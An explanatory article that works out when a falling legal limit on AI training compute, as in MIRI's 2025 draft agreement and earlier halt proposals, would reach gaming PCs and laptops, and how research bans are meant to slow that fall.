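# When a falling limit on AI training compute reaches personal computers

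## Limits on training compute and why they would have to fall

A training-compute limit is a legal cap on how much calculation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI). Several proposals to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks, use such a cap as one of their main tools. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less calculation, so a limit that blocks a dangerous AI this year may allow it a few years later unless someone lowers it. A limit that keeps falling will in time reach what a home computer can do, and a government enforcing it would then have to monitor the machines people use for work, games and private letters. Supporters and critics of a halt disagree about whether that would happen, how soon, and how much it should count against the idea.

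### What the limit counts

A current AI model consists mostly of numbers called parameters, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. A training run is the computation that sets these numbers. The computer feeds examples through the model, measures the error in the output, slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. Developers normally start with one long run on a very large body of text and other data (pre-training), then do shorter runs that fit the model to conversation, programming or some other use (post-training). Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, and it does not change the parameters.

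A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes. People write these totals as powers of ten. For example, 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros, and it is a hundred times as large as 10^22. A developer can estimate the total fairly accurately before starting. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, so training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

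That advance knowledge is the main reason for capping FLOP. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that argues for a halt, would prefer to cap capability itself. But MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody can know what an AI can do until after training, when an AI with catastrophic capabilities may already be impossible to contain. Inspectors can enforce a FLOP limit before the dangerous model exists. Outsiders can check the total by monitoring the chips, and because the total rises with the money and hardware a project needs, the limit is hard to cross by accident.

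FLOP also track capability, but only roughly, as MIRI acknowledges. A model with good data and algorithms can beat one that used more FLOP on worse ones. The effect of computation spent on post-training or inference is much less well understood than that of computation spent on pre-training, and how to count FLOP is still unsettled. The best-known forecasting tool, the "scaling laws" that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, relates pre-training FLOP to a model's error at predicting held-out data. To work out what level of FLOP is dangerous for a treaty, someone would have to translate that error into real abilities, such as the ability to do AI research unaided, and no one has a reliable way to do so. The laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay fixed, which they currently don't.

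### Why a fixed cap loosens

Algorithmic progress is the improvement in methods and data that lets developers reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today, that the law bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After one year, training the model takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP and is still illegal. After two years it takes 10^24 FLOP, and anyone may legally do it even though the law hasn't changed.

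To keep the permitted capability constant, the cap would have to fall as fast as the compute needed to reach that capability. If that compute falls threefold each year, a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP would have to be 10^24 / 3^t after *t* years: about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year, 1.1 × 10^23 after two, and 4 × 10^21 after five. MIRI's researchers mostly use this threefold rate, from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, but suspect that the recent pace has been much faster. A faster or slower decline would change when the cap has to reach a given level, but the cap would still have to fall.

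Unlike older arms-control limits, a limit on training compute would have to fall to keep restricting the same capabilities, because a given number of FLOP produces more capability every year. MIRI's researchers cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, as a precedent for writing a number into an agreement. It is a fair precedent for the form of the limit, but the treaty's number did not have to fall, since a kiloton released the same energy in 1990 as in 1974.

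### Two proposals from 2023

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the first prominent call for a falling limit, in TIME magazine in March 2023. An open letter had just asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months, which he thought was far too short. He wanted to halt large new runs worldwide and indefinitely, shut down the big clusters of graphics chips (GPUs) on which companies train their models, and track every GPU sold, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He also asked governments to set a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, and to "move it downward over the coming years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms".

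Yudkowsky explains why the limit on training compute should fall, but he gives no starting figure, rate of decline or minimum. He also wrote that making superhuman AI safe could very reasonably take half as long as the sixty-odd years the field had needed to reach its present abilities, or at least thirty years. If algorithms kept improving for even part of that time, nothing in his proposal would keep the limit from falling to what a home computer can do.

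A draft treaty from November of the same year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) by Andrea Miotti and a co-author, would ban AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", initially 10^24 FLOP, and require safeguards for systems above a "Danger Threshold", initially 10^21. Under its third article, the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the upper threshold. The drafters wrote into the article that dangerous AI would take fewer computing resources over time, so they expected the threshold to fall, but they did not specify by how much. An international agency, which the parties would still have to agree to create, would later take over the adjustments and could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build such AI safely.

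### The numbers in the MIRI draft

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It contains an example agreement, written out article by article, for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement sets three limits on training. The right-hand column below shows how long sixteen H100s, data-centre chips made by NVIDIA, would take to reach each limit.

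| Total training compute | Rule in the MIRI draft | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^22 FLOP | Allowed only with prior approval and monitoring | about 7 days |
| Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban on post-training, including any further training of models that predate the agreement | about 73 days |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | about 2 years |

Anyone may train a model below 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between this lower limit and the upper limit, a developer must submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and on-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing. The agreement's technical body may also authorise exceptions, some above 10^24 FLOP, for uses such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

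A fourth limit, on hardware, bars anyone from keeping a set of AI chips with more computing speed than 16 H100s outside a declared and monitored facility. The draft measures speed in "H100-equivalents", each equal to 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format. Chips count as one set if they sit in the same place, if links totaling more than 25 gigabits per second connect them, or if they work together on the same job, so an owner can't escape the rule by spreading a cluster over several rooms.

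The hardware limit exists to make the training limits enforceable. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second if they use 8-bit numbers, which roughly double the chip's speed, and achieve half of their theoretical maximum. At that rate, a hidden cluster of the largest permitted size would reach 10^22 FLOP in a week but would need 730 days to reach 10^24. MIRI calls a run of that length unprecedented and thinks someone might well notice it.

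If the coalition lowers the limit on training compute, it also has to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters to keep prohibited training runs equally slow. For example, if it cuts the training limit from 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP to offset one year of threefold progress, sixteen unmonitored H100s can reach the prohibited size in about eight months. To restore the two-year barrier, the coalition would have to cut the permitted cluster from sixteen H100s to a little over five. Scher and colleagues write that, under their own scheme, the size of cluster that needs monitoring falls threefold a year along with the compute requirement, and that ordinary consumer computers eventually become dangerous if the trend continues.

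### Why these levels

Nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence, and MIRI doesn't claim to. Its researchers describe their choice of limit as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little, given the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement starts. The lower limit is a second gamble, that even secret, illegal research will not make superintelligence possible with an unmonitored run of 10^22 FLOP. Given this uncertainty, they prefer to err on the low side, and they set the ban below the compute used to train the leading models of 2025, which they did not consider dangerous in the relevant sense. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues use for comparison, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. A run at the 10^24 limit would cost around a million dollars.

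Part of the gap allows for algorithmic progress before the agreement starts. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years after publication. At MIRI's working figure of threefold progress a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then produce a model as good as one that took 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP in late 2025. That range includes DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120B and extends somewhat beyond them, so the cap would at first permit models about as good as the ones it had been set below. This is compatible with the draft's main aim of preventing superintelligence. Someone who wanted to freeze AI at its present level, say out of concern for jobs, would need a lower cap or an earlier start.

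The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had released the parameters of many of them for anyone to download. An agreement could no longer stop people from running the released models, but it could still stop them from making large improvements by further training. If a model is already strong, a run well under 10^24 FLOP might be enough for such improvements.

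The lowest limits were meant to leave ordinary people alone. Models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far looked harmless, and a hobbyist is unlikely to use that much compute by accident. The permitted cluster of sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues remark that a few old games consoles would not add up to a violation. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary*, a plain-language version of the agreement, estimates that one H100 is three to ten times as fast as most consumer PC hardware. On that estimate, the permitted cluster equals 48 to 160 home computers, so the draft as it stands is far from restricting what someone can do with a PC at home.

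The limit may have to fall, but Scher and colleagues think sixteen chips is already about as low as they can go. Intelligence services can easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They chose sixteen partly because lower limits would be even harder to enforce, and MIRI concedes that clusters of sixteen probably can't be monitored reliably either. The draft's notes nevertheless mention the possibility of cutting the limit to eight.

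MIRI has not revised any of these numbers in 2026, and most of the first year of the margin has now passed. The May summary repeats them. The conference version of the paper, which Scher and colleagues published on 15 July, keeps the ban at 10^24, the monitoring at 10^22 and the cluster limit at sixteen. The MIRI governance team's list of posts, which runs to September, contains no new thresholds, though an August entry is a study of how growing use of computation at inference affects training-compute limits in general.

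### Who could lower them

The draft makes a Coalition Technical Body responsible for monitoring the thresholds, under a Director-General whom the Executive Council appoints for four years and can recall. The body may test models trained within the legal limits to see how much capability a given number of FLOP now produces. If that capability is rising, it can propose a change. Where inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General alone may change the FLOP thresholds or the permitted cluster size immediately, and the change lasts thirty days.

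An emergency cut lapses after a month unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, though it may admit others. It makes such decisions by consensus, so either country could block approval and let the cut lapse, however urgent the other thought it. If the Council deadlocks over lowering a FLOP limit while algorithms are still improving, the limit stays the same but people can legally train increasingly capable AI under it.

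The MIRI draft does not require anyone to lower the limits on a timetable. The Executive Council must hold a review conference every three years, compared with every year in the 2023 treaty, and neither the conference nor the technical body has a target to meet. Yudkowsky's formula lowers the limits by default, whereas the MIRI draft leaves them unchanged until someone argues for changing them and both governments agree.

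The difference is at least partly deliberate. The draft also restricts research that would reduce the compute needed to train AI. If those restrictions worked perfectly, the compute needed for a given capability would stop falling and the cap could stay where it was. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some progress may continue despite the ban, which is why they want newly trained models to be tested. If progress does continue, the thresholds would have to be lowered.

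## How soon a falling limit would reach a home computer

How long a falling limit takes to reach a home computer depends on where it starts, what the computer can do, and how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Let *L* be the starting limit, *m* the machine's capacity in the same units, and *r* the yearly efficiency factor, which is 3 if the compute requirement falls threefold a year. After *t* years the limit stands at *L* / *r*^*t*. It meets the machine when that equals *m*, so

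years = ln(*L* / *m*) / ln(*r*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Because of the logarithm, mistakes about the machine matter less than one might expect. With *r* at 3, the limit reaches a machine twice as fast only seven or eight months sooner, and a machine ten times slower about two years later. A mistake about *r* is worse, since it stretches or shrinks the whole answer.

### From sixteen data-centre chips to one gaming PC

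The MIRI draft's limit on unmonitored chips starts at 16 H100-equivalents, which MIRI likens to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Dividing the limit by three each year reduces it to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two, 0.6 after three and 0.2 after four. If an H100 is three to ten times as fast as a home PC, as MIRI estimates, the PC equals 0.33 to 0.1 of an H100, and the limit reaches it after 3.5 to 4.6 years. The limit reaches a laptop 300 times slower than an H100 after about 7.7 years.

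The specifications of current graphics cards, which do nearly all of a gaming PC's AI work, fit this fairly well. HMC-Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs* lists 209.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the RTX 5090, a top gaming card, compared with 990 trillion for the H100. Codesota's *Hardware* (2026), an April list of chips and prices, covers two slower cards. The gaming-laptop figure below is an estimate, scaled down from the desktop card using the peak AI speeds in HMC-Tech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture GPUs List*.

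| Machine | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Share of an H100 | Years until the chip limit reaches it, at 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 209.5 | 0.21 | 3.9 |
| RTX 4090 | 165.2 | 0.17 | 4.2 |
| RTX 5080 | 112.6 | 0.11 | 4.5 |
| RTX 5090 laptop version (95 watts) | about 88 | 0.09 | 4.7 |
| Laptop 300 times slower than an H100 | 3.3 | 0.003 | 7.7 |

MIRI's range therefore describes gaming PCs well, but MIRI applies it to "most consumer PC hardware", which seems wrong. The RTX 5080 alone has a list price of $999, and most home computers have no comparable graphics card. The last row may be more accurate for an ordinary household.

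The online appendices to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, put the H100 at tens to thousands of times the speed of a standard computer, meaning its central processor (CPU). A reader objected that a rule on AI chips would affect graphics cards first, and that most of a laptop's computing power is in its graphics processor. A contributor to the passage agreed that graphics cards would be affected first and thought the H100 was probably less than ten times as fast as the best of them. The contributor still defended the CPU comparison as a guide to how burdensome a treaty would be, because a ban on the top gaming cards would be tolerable, while a ban on ordinary laptops would be very burdensome or impossible. The contributor guessed that an H100 is 3 to 300 times better than most laptops at AI tasks, but knew of no good published measurement.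 The 7.7-year figure for a slow laptop assumes the upper end of that range.

The draft's unit is also ambiguous for gaming cards. Scher and colleagues define it by 16-bit speed or by a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 15,840. TPP, which US export rules also use, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each input. The two definitions agree for an H100, but the RTX 5090 can run faster by keeping running totals in 16 bits instead of 32. In that mode it performs 419 trillion operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 6,700 and makes it worth 0.42 of an H100. The limit would then reach it after 3.3 years instead of 3.9.

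Some places with many computers would come under the rule well before any household did. The draft counts chips in the same building together, and hardware not designed for AI can count as an AI chip if someone could effectively repurpose it. The limit would fall to 5.3 H100-equivalents (about 25 RTX 5090s) after one year and 1.8 (about eight) after two. An internet café with a few dozen good gaming PCs could exceed the limit two or three years before a single PC did.

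### A year of training on one PC

The calculation for the limits on total training compute also depends on how long the computer runs. An RTX 5090 has a theoretical speed of 209.5 × 10^12 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At half that speed, it would perform about 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year (about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds). If the limits fell threefold a year, the monitoring limit of 10^22 FLOP would reach this level in about one year, the post-training limit of 10^23 in about 3.1 years, and the general ban at 10^24 in about 5.2 years.

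After one year, the owner of a home computer would need prior approval from American and Chinese inspectors for a very long training run. After three years, it would be illegal to use a year's computing to further train an open-weight model from before the agreement. After five years, any training at that scale would be illegal.

The dates move with the number format and the length of the run:

| Use of the RTX 5090, at half its theoretical speed | FLOP supplied | Years until the monitoring limit reaches it | Years until the ban reaches it |
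|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, one month | 2.7 × 10^20 | 3.3 | 7.5 |
| 16-bit, one year | 3.3 × 10^21 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| 8-bit with 32-bit totals, one year | 6.6 × 10^21 | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| 8-bit with 16-bit totals, one year | 1.3 × 10^22 | already over | 3.9 |

The draft counts FLOP either as 16-bit equivalents or in the format actually used, whichever is higher, so using a smaller number format doesn't reduce the count. In its fastest 8-bit mode, the card would pass 10^22 FLOP in about nine months, so one gaming PC can in theory exceed the monitoring limit even before it is lowered. But that mode adds up its results at low precision, and the rounding errors might ruin a long training run. MIRI's expectation that hobbyists won't cross the limit by accident still looks sound, because a nine-month training run is unlikely to be accidental.

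Advertised speeds can mislead here. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page gives 3,352 trillion AI operations per second, sixteen times the 16-bit figure used above. The larger number is for 4-bit arithmetic when the chip can skip half the work because many of the values are zero. Using it in the formula alongside the H100's 990 would make one gaming card appear faster than three data-centre chips.

The formula leaves out memory, which restricts what a PC can do with its FLOP. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes and the H100 has 80. Common training methods need roughly 16 bytes per parameter to hold the parameter, its latest adjustment and some running averages, so one RTX 5090 has room to train about 2 billion parameters and sixteen H100s have room for about 80 billion. By the six-operations rule, the PC's 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP would train a 2-billion-parameter model on about 275 billion tokens. The owner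 could therefore use the whole year's compute on a small model, but a larger one would have to sit partly in the computer's ordinary memory, which slows training. Scher and colleagues leave memory out of their unit because they think it matters less than operations per second. For a lone PC, this omission probably makes the dates above somewhat too early.

### Measurements of the yearly rate

All the dates so far are based on a threefold fall each year, but published estimates of the rate vary widely. An early study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), found that the compute needed to train an image classifier to the level of AlexNet, a landmark model from 2012, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

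The threefold figure is from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho, of the research institute Epoch AI. The study covers 2012 to 2023 and deals mainly with pre-training, so it largely misses any gains from better post-training. The threefold figure is also an average, and progress was uneven. The study attributes a 7.2-fold reduction in the compute needed to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate, so a breakthrough of that size during a halt would bring each date forward by the same amount.

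Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate again from newer and broader data. Tests of AI models become too easy within a few years, which makes old and new models hard to compare. The researchers therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as

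*C* = *k* ln(*F*) + *b*

where *k* measures how much capability extra compute buys and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If *b* rises by some amount, ln(*F*) can fall by that amount divided by *k* without any loss of capability.

Estimating *k* required models that differed in size but not in method. Only three families had enough data: Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, which makes the yearly saving e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

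The sixfold figure has a range of 1 to 50, mostly because *k* is uncertain. The first two families gave central estimates of fivefold and fourfold, and LLaMA 3.1 gave twentyfold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. When they followed the models with the best algorithms for their time, instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold. They also assumed the same rate at every scale, although savings might come faster in very large runs than in small ones.

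MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate and uses a more direct method. It measures performance on the Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests that the firm Artificial Analysis compiles. For each level of performance, it finds the first model to reach that level and each later model that did so with less training compute than any before it, then fits a line through them. The slope gives the yearly reduction in the training compute needed to reach that level. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median reduction across levels was sixteenfold a year, and an average using the author's subjective weights was 57-fold, rounded up to 60 in the title.

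As a check, the author compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed would fall about fortyfold in a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and it cost more to run, so higher inference costs offset some of the saving in training.

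The slopes at individual levels vary widely, from about twofold to about 30,000-fold a year in the main analysis. The steepest began with Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute, and a model that used far less matched its level about a week later. The author acknowledges that nobody made a tenfold algorithmic improvement in that week, though the slope stayed steep without Grok 3. Ho and colleagues had tried nearly the same method in an appendix and called it quite unreliable. Their estimates ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold.

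Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, made a similar criticism of MIRI's estimate. He first blamed the result on two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. When the estimate's author reran the numbers without them, the weighted average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and Shah withdrew the point. He still argued that developers increasingly tune new models to the tests and that reasoning models use more compute at inference in place of training compute. But he agreed that threefold is too low for the kind of progress MIRI measured, and his own forecast for the year to September 2026 implied a roughly 13-fold saving.

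*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* weighs its headline figure against other studies and gives a forecast of about twentyfold progress over the following year, with an 80% chance of between 2 and 200. One of those studies, by Gundlach and colleagues, examined the prices charged for running models and put efficiency progress at only about threefold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts progress at several times a year, possibly ten or more, and warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

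Here are the dates for the RTX 5090 at three of these rates. The training limits assume a year of 16-bit arithmetic at half speed.

| Limit | At 3× a year | At 6× a year | At 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, 10^22 FLOP | 1.0 years | 0.6 years | 0.3 years |
| Post-training, 10^23 FLOP | 3.1 years | 1.9 years | 0.8 years |
| Unmonitored chips, 16 H100-equivalents | 3.9 years | 2.4 years | 1.1 years |
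| Ban, 10^24 FLOP | 5.2 years | 3.2 years | 1.4 years |

If the chip limit fell sixtyfold a year, it would reach even the slow laptop in about two years. At the bottom of Ho and colleagues' range, a rate of 1, the compute requirement doesn't fall, so the limit doesn't either. Across MIRI's interval of 2 to 200, the chip limit would take between ten months and about six years to reach the RTX 5090.

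### Catching up and moving the frontier

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability some model already has. Frontier progress is the contribution of better methods to capabilities no model has yet reached. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it requires estimating what the old methods would have achieved with far more compute than anyone gave them. Researchers usually do this by training small models with the old methods and extrapolating.

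Catching up is probably easier. A developer can use an existing strong model to write training data for a smaller one, or train the smaller model to imitate the strong one's outputs (distillation). Developers also know that the goal is achievable, and often know roughly how the first team did it. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate because a distilled model's compute total omits the compute used to train the model it imitates. MIRI counts them, arguing that existing models will help to train later ones.

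The right rate for a treaty depends on what the limit is meant to prevent. If it is meant to stop people from reproducing an existing model, catch-up is the relevant rate and MIRI is right to include distillation. But superintelligence doesn't exist, and if a halt works, there will be no superintelligent model to copy. A reader commenting on MIRI's estimate pointed out that if the savings come mostly from distillation, the consequences for governance are less dire, because someone must first pay for the expensive model. The limit in the sixtyfold column therefore probably falls too fast if its only purpose is to prevent superintelligence.

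That doesn't justify using the threefold column, because the 2024 figure mostly leaves out post-training. Open-weight models from before the halt would also remain available as teachers, at least up to their own level. Sixfold is a reasonable middle case, but the evidence for it comes from only three model families, all from one company, so it would be a mistake to plan around 2.4 years as if it were a measurement. None of these estimates account for research restrictions, which might slow the rate.

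### Faster consumer chips

The calculation has so far kept the home computer fixed while the limit came down to meet it. Consumer chips also improve, and Hernandez and Brown observed that gains in hardware and algorithms multiply. If the PC gets faster by a factor *g* each year, the formula becomes

years = ln(*L* / *m*) / (ln(*r*) + ln(*g*))

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an Epoch AI estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. The raw speed of gaming cards has grown at roughly that rate. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive*, the RTX 4090 was 132% faster than the RTX 3090 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and the RTX 5090 was 27% faster than the 4090. That works out to just under 1.3-fold a year over the four years and four months between the 3090 and the 5090, but most of the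 gain came with the 4090. The 5090 gave buyers hardly any more speed per dollar than the 4090, because the list price rose from $1,599 to $1,999, according to Codesota.

If *g* is 1.3 and algorithms improve threefold a year, the chip limit reaches a top gaming PC after 3.2 years instead of 3.9, and the training ban reaches it after 4.2 years instead of 5.2. If algorithms improve sixtyfold a year, hardware improvement makes almost no difference to these times.

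Hardware matters most if algorithms stop improving. The limits could then stay where they were, but home computers would still get faster. If their speed grew 1.3-fold a year, then in about four years a new PC could reach the monitoring limit of 10^22 FLOP by running for a year. A single consumer card would match sixteen H100s after about sixteen years, and after about twenty-two years it could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year's run. Consumer chips may not keep improving at this rate for that long, and the draft would restrict research on faster AI chips as well as on algorithms.

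## MIRI's answer: stop the research so the limit need not fall so far

Scher and colleagues at MIRI agree that a limit that keeps falling will eventually reach home computers. They don't know whether anyone could monitor consumer machines, and they call doing so "certainly not morally desirable" whether or not it would work. They give this as a reason to ban AI research. The ban is meant to keep the limit from falling that far.

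They aren't enthusiastic about the ban either. They say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but a halt can't work without it. AI improves through more computation and better algorithms, so if a law restricts only one, progress continues through the other. Scher (2025) made the same argument in an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* People often tell him that nobody could ever ban AI research, and he answered that a ban is "only a little crazy".

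### How research could defeat the limit

One risk is that the compute requirement keeps falling at its usual pace. A ban might slow this fall without stopping it. The table shows how long the limit on unmonitored chips, which starts at sixteen H100s, would then take to reach two home machines, assuming the machines get no faster.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until the limit reaches an RTX 5090 | Years until it reaches a laptop 300 times slower than an H100 |
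|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| 2-fold | 6.2 | 12 |
| 1.5-fold | 11 | 21 |
| 1.2-fold | 24 | 46 |
| 1.1-fold | 45 | 89 |

In 2023 Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe could take at least thirty years. To keep the limit above a top gaming card for that long, the research ban would have to slow its fall to about 1.15-fold a year. The limit could fall about 1.3-fold a year and still stay above the slow laptop. The ban could therefore miss some research without putting ordinary laptops over the limit, but it would have to prevent most of the current progress, and even more if the true rate is sixfold a year or higher.

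Progress could also come in a jump. If a discovery during a halt saved as much compute as the transformer did (7.2-fold), a capability that had required 10^24 FLOP would require 1.4 × 10^23. Sixteen hidden H100s could supply that in about 100 days instead of two years. To make this take two years again, the coalition would immediately have to cut the permitted cluster to about 2.2 H100s, or roughly ten RTX 5090s.

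Steady progress would give governments plenty of warning that the agreement was becoming unstable, but a sudden jump might give them very little. Inspectors test legally trained models, and those tests would not reveal a method that someone used only in secret. Scher and colleagues worry in particular about discoveries that make much better use of computation after pre-training. Anyone with such a method could apply it to the strong open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

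The last risk is that someone builds dangerous AI without deep learning, the current method of training large neural networks on huge amounts of data. Scher and colleagues mention brain-inspired AI, evolutionary methods and the older style of AI built from hand-written rules. They expect such alternatives to need far less computation, and they acknowledge that their agreement would fail if one succeeded. A few researchers with commonly available hardware might be able to develop one, and the limits on training compute and chip clusters would not hinder them.

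This risk is the most speculative. The drafters' evidence that much better algorithms exist is that people learn from far less data than current AI models do. That makes a more efficient method plausible, but it doesn't show whether anyone is close to finding one or whether it would run on a PC.

### What the agreement would restrict

Article VIII of the MIRI draft mainly covers work on better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training it outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. Research for a particular use, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or medical diagnosis, stays legal as long as it doesn't advance general capabilities toward superintelligence.

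A Research Controls division within the coalition's technical body would classify all restricted research as controlled or banned. Controlled research could continue, but each government would have to monitor it and let the division review it. Nobody could carry out banned research, pay for it, teach it, publish it or provide chips for it. The list is broad so that it would cover, for instance, a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third.

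The draft leaves it to the division to sort particular topics into the two classes, and the division could move the boundary as the field changed. The Director-General's thirty-day emergency powers would apply here too.

The technical body would also keep a whitelist of approved training methods, and training runs above the monitoring limit of 10^22 FLOP could use only those methods. Inspectors would read the code before approving a run. Scher and colleagues intend this partly to catch illegal research, since a new method in the code suggests that someone has been doing it. The whitelist also makes a secret discovery less useful, because its owner couldn't use it in an approved run. But the whitelist doesn't apply below 10^22 FLOP, and a year of ordinary 16-bit training on an RTX 5090 stays under that limit.

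The restrictions on chips cover faster or more efficient designs and better manufacturing methods. A more efficient chip uses less electricity for the same work, which makes a secret data centre harder to find, and a new manufacturing method might let someone produce untracked chips. To avoid restricting home computers, a thirty-year halt would also have to slow the development of consumer chips, because at their recent rate of improvement a single card would match sixteen H100s after about sixteen years.

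It isn't clear whether the draft covers gaming cards. Its broad definition of AI chips seems to include them, but Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors at the factory identify AI chips by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive type that gaming cards like the RTX 5090 don't use. They leave the exact definition to an annex that nobody has written.

### Watching researchers instead of computers

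Article IX's measures for enforcing the research restrictions mostly concern people. Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers working near the restricted areas, penalised violations, and gave people a secure way to report restricted discoveries made by accident. The United States and China could also interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in organisations such as former AI laboratories.

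MIRI thinks the research can be stopped because few people can do it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to building the most advanced models. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. A government could plausibly keep track of 5,000 people but not tens of millions, so the plan depends on the important discoveries still coming from a small group.

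The penalties might be severe. The drafters cite the fines and prison terms in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and they suggest in a footnote that countries might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The act is also their main precedent for restricting the research itself. It makes information about producing nuclear weapons secret by default from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out alone. American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

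Scher called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points. He also pointed out that tracking researchers only works while they are mainly human. If AI systems did most of the research, inspectors would have to find out what people were asking those systems to do, which he thought would be much harder.

### A narrower ban in the November text

An earlier version of the agreement, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same basic structure but goes further by explicitly mentioning consumer hardware in Article VIII.

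| Subject | Web draft | November 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that raises capability or efficiency | Improvements that would significantly raise general-purpose AI toward superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the compute needed |
| Training outside data centres | Distributed training, and methods optimised for widely available or consumer hardware | Distributed training that would enable superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and methods specifically optimised to evade the FLOP limits |
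| AI other than machine learning | All research | Research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification |
| Tracking of researchers | Employment and whereabouts | Employment |
| Whitelist of training methods | None | Required above 10^22 FLOP |

Suppose a hobbyist finds a way to fine-tune a small language model on a gaming card using less memory. Under the web draft, this would be restricted research, even if the resulting model were far from superintelligent. Under the November text, it probably wouldn't be, unless the method dramatically reduced the compute needed for general-purpose AI or helped people evade the limits.

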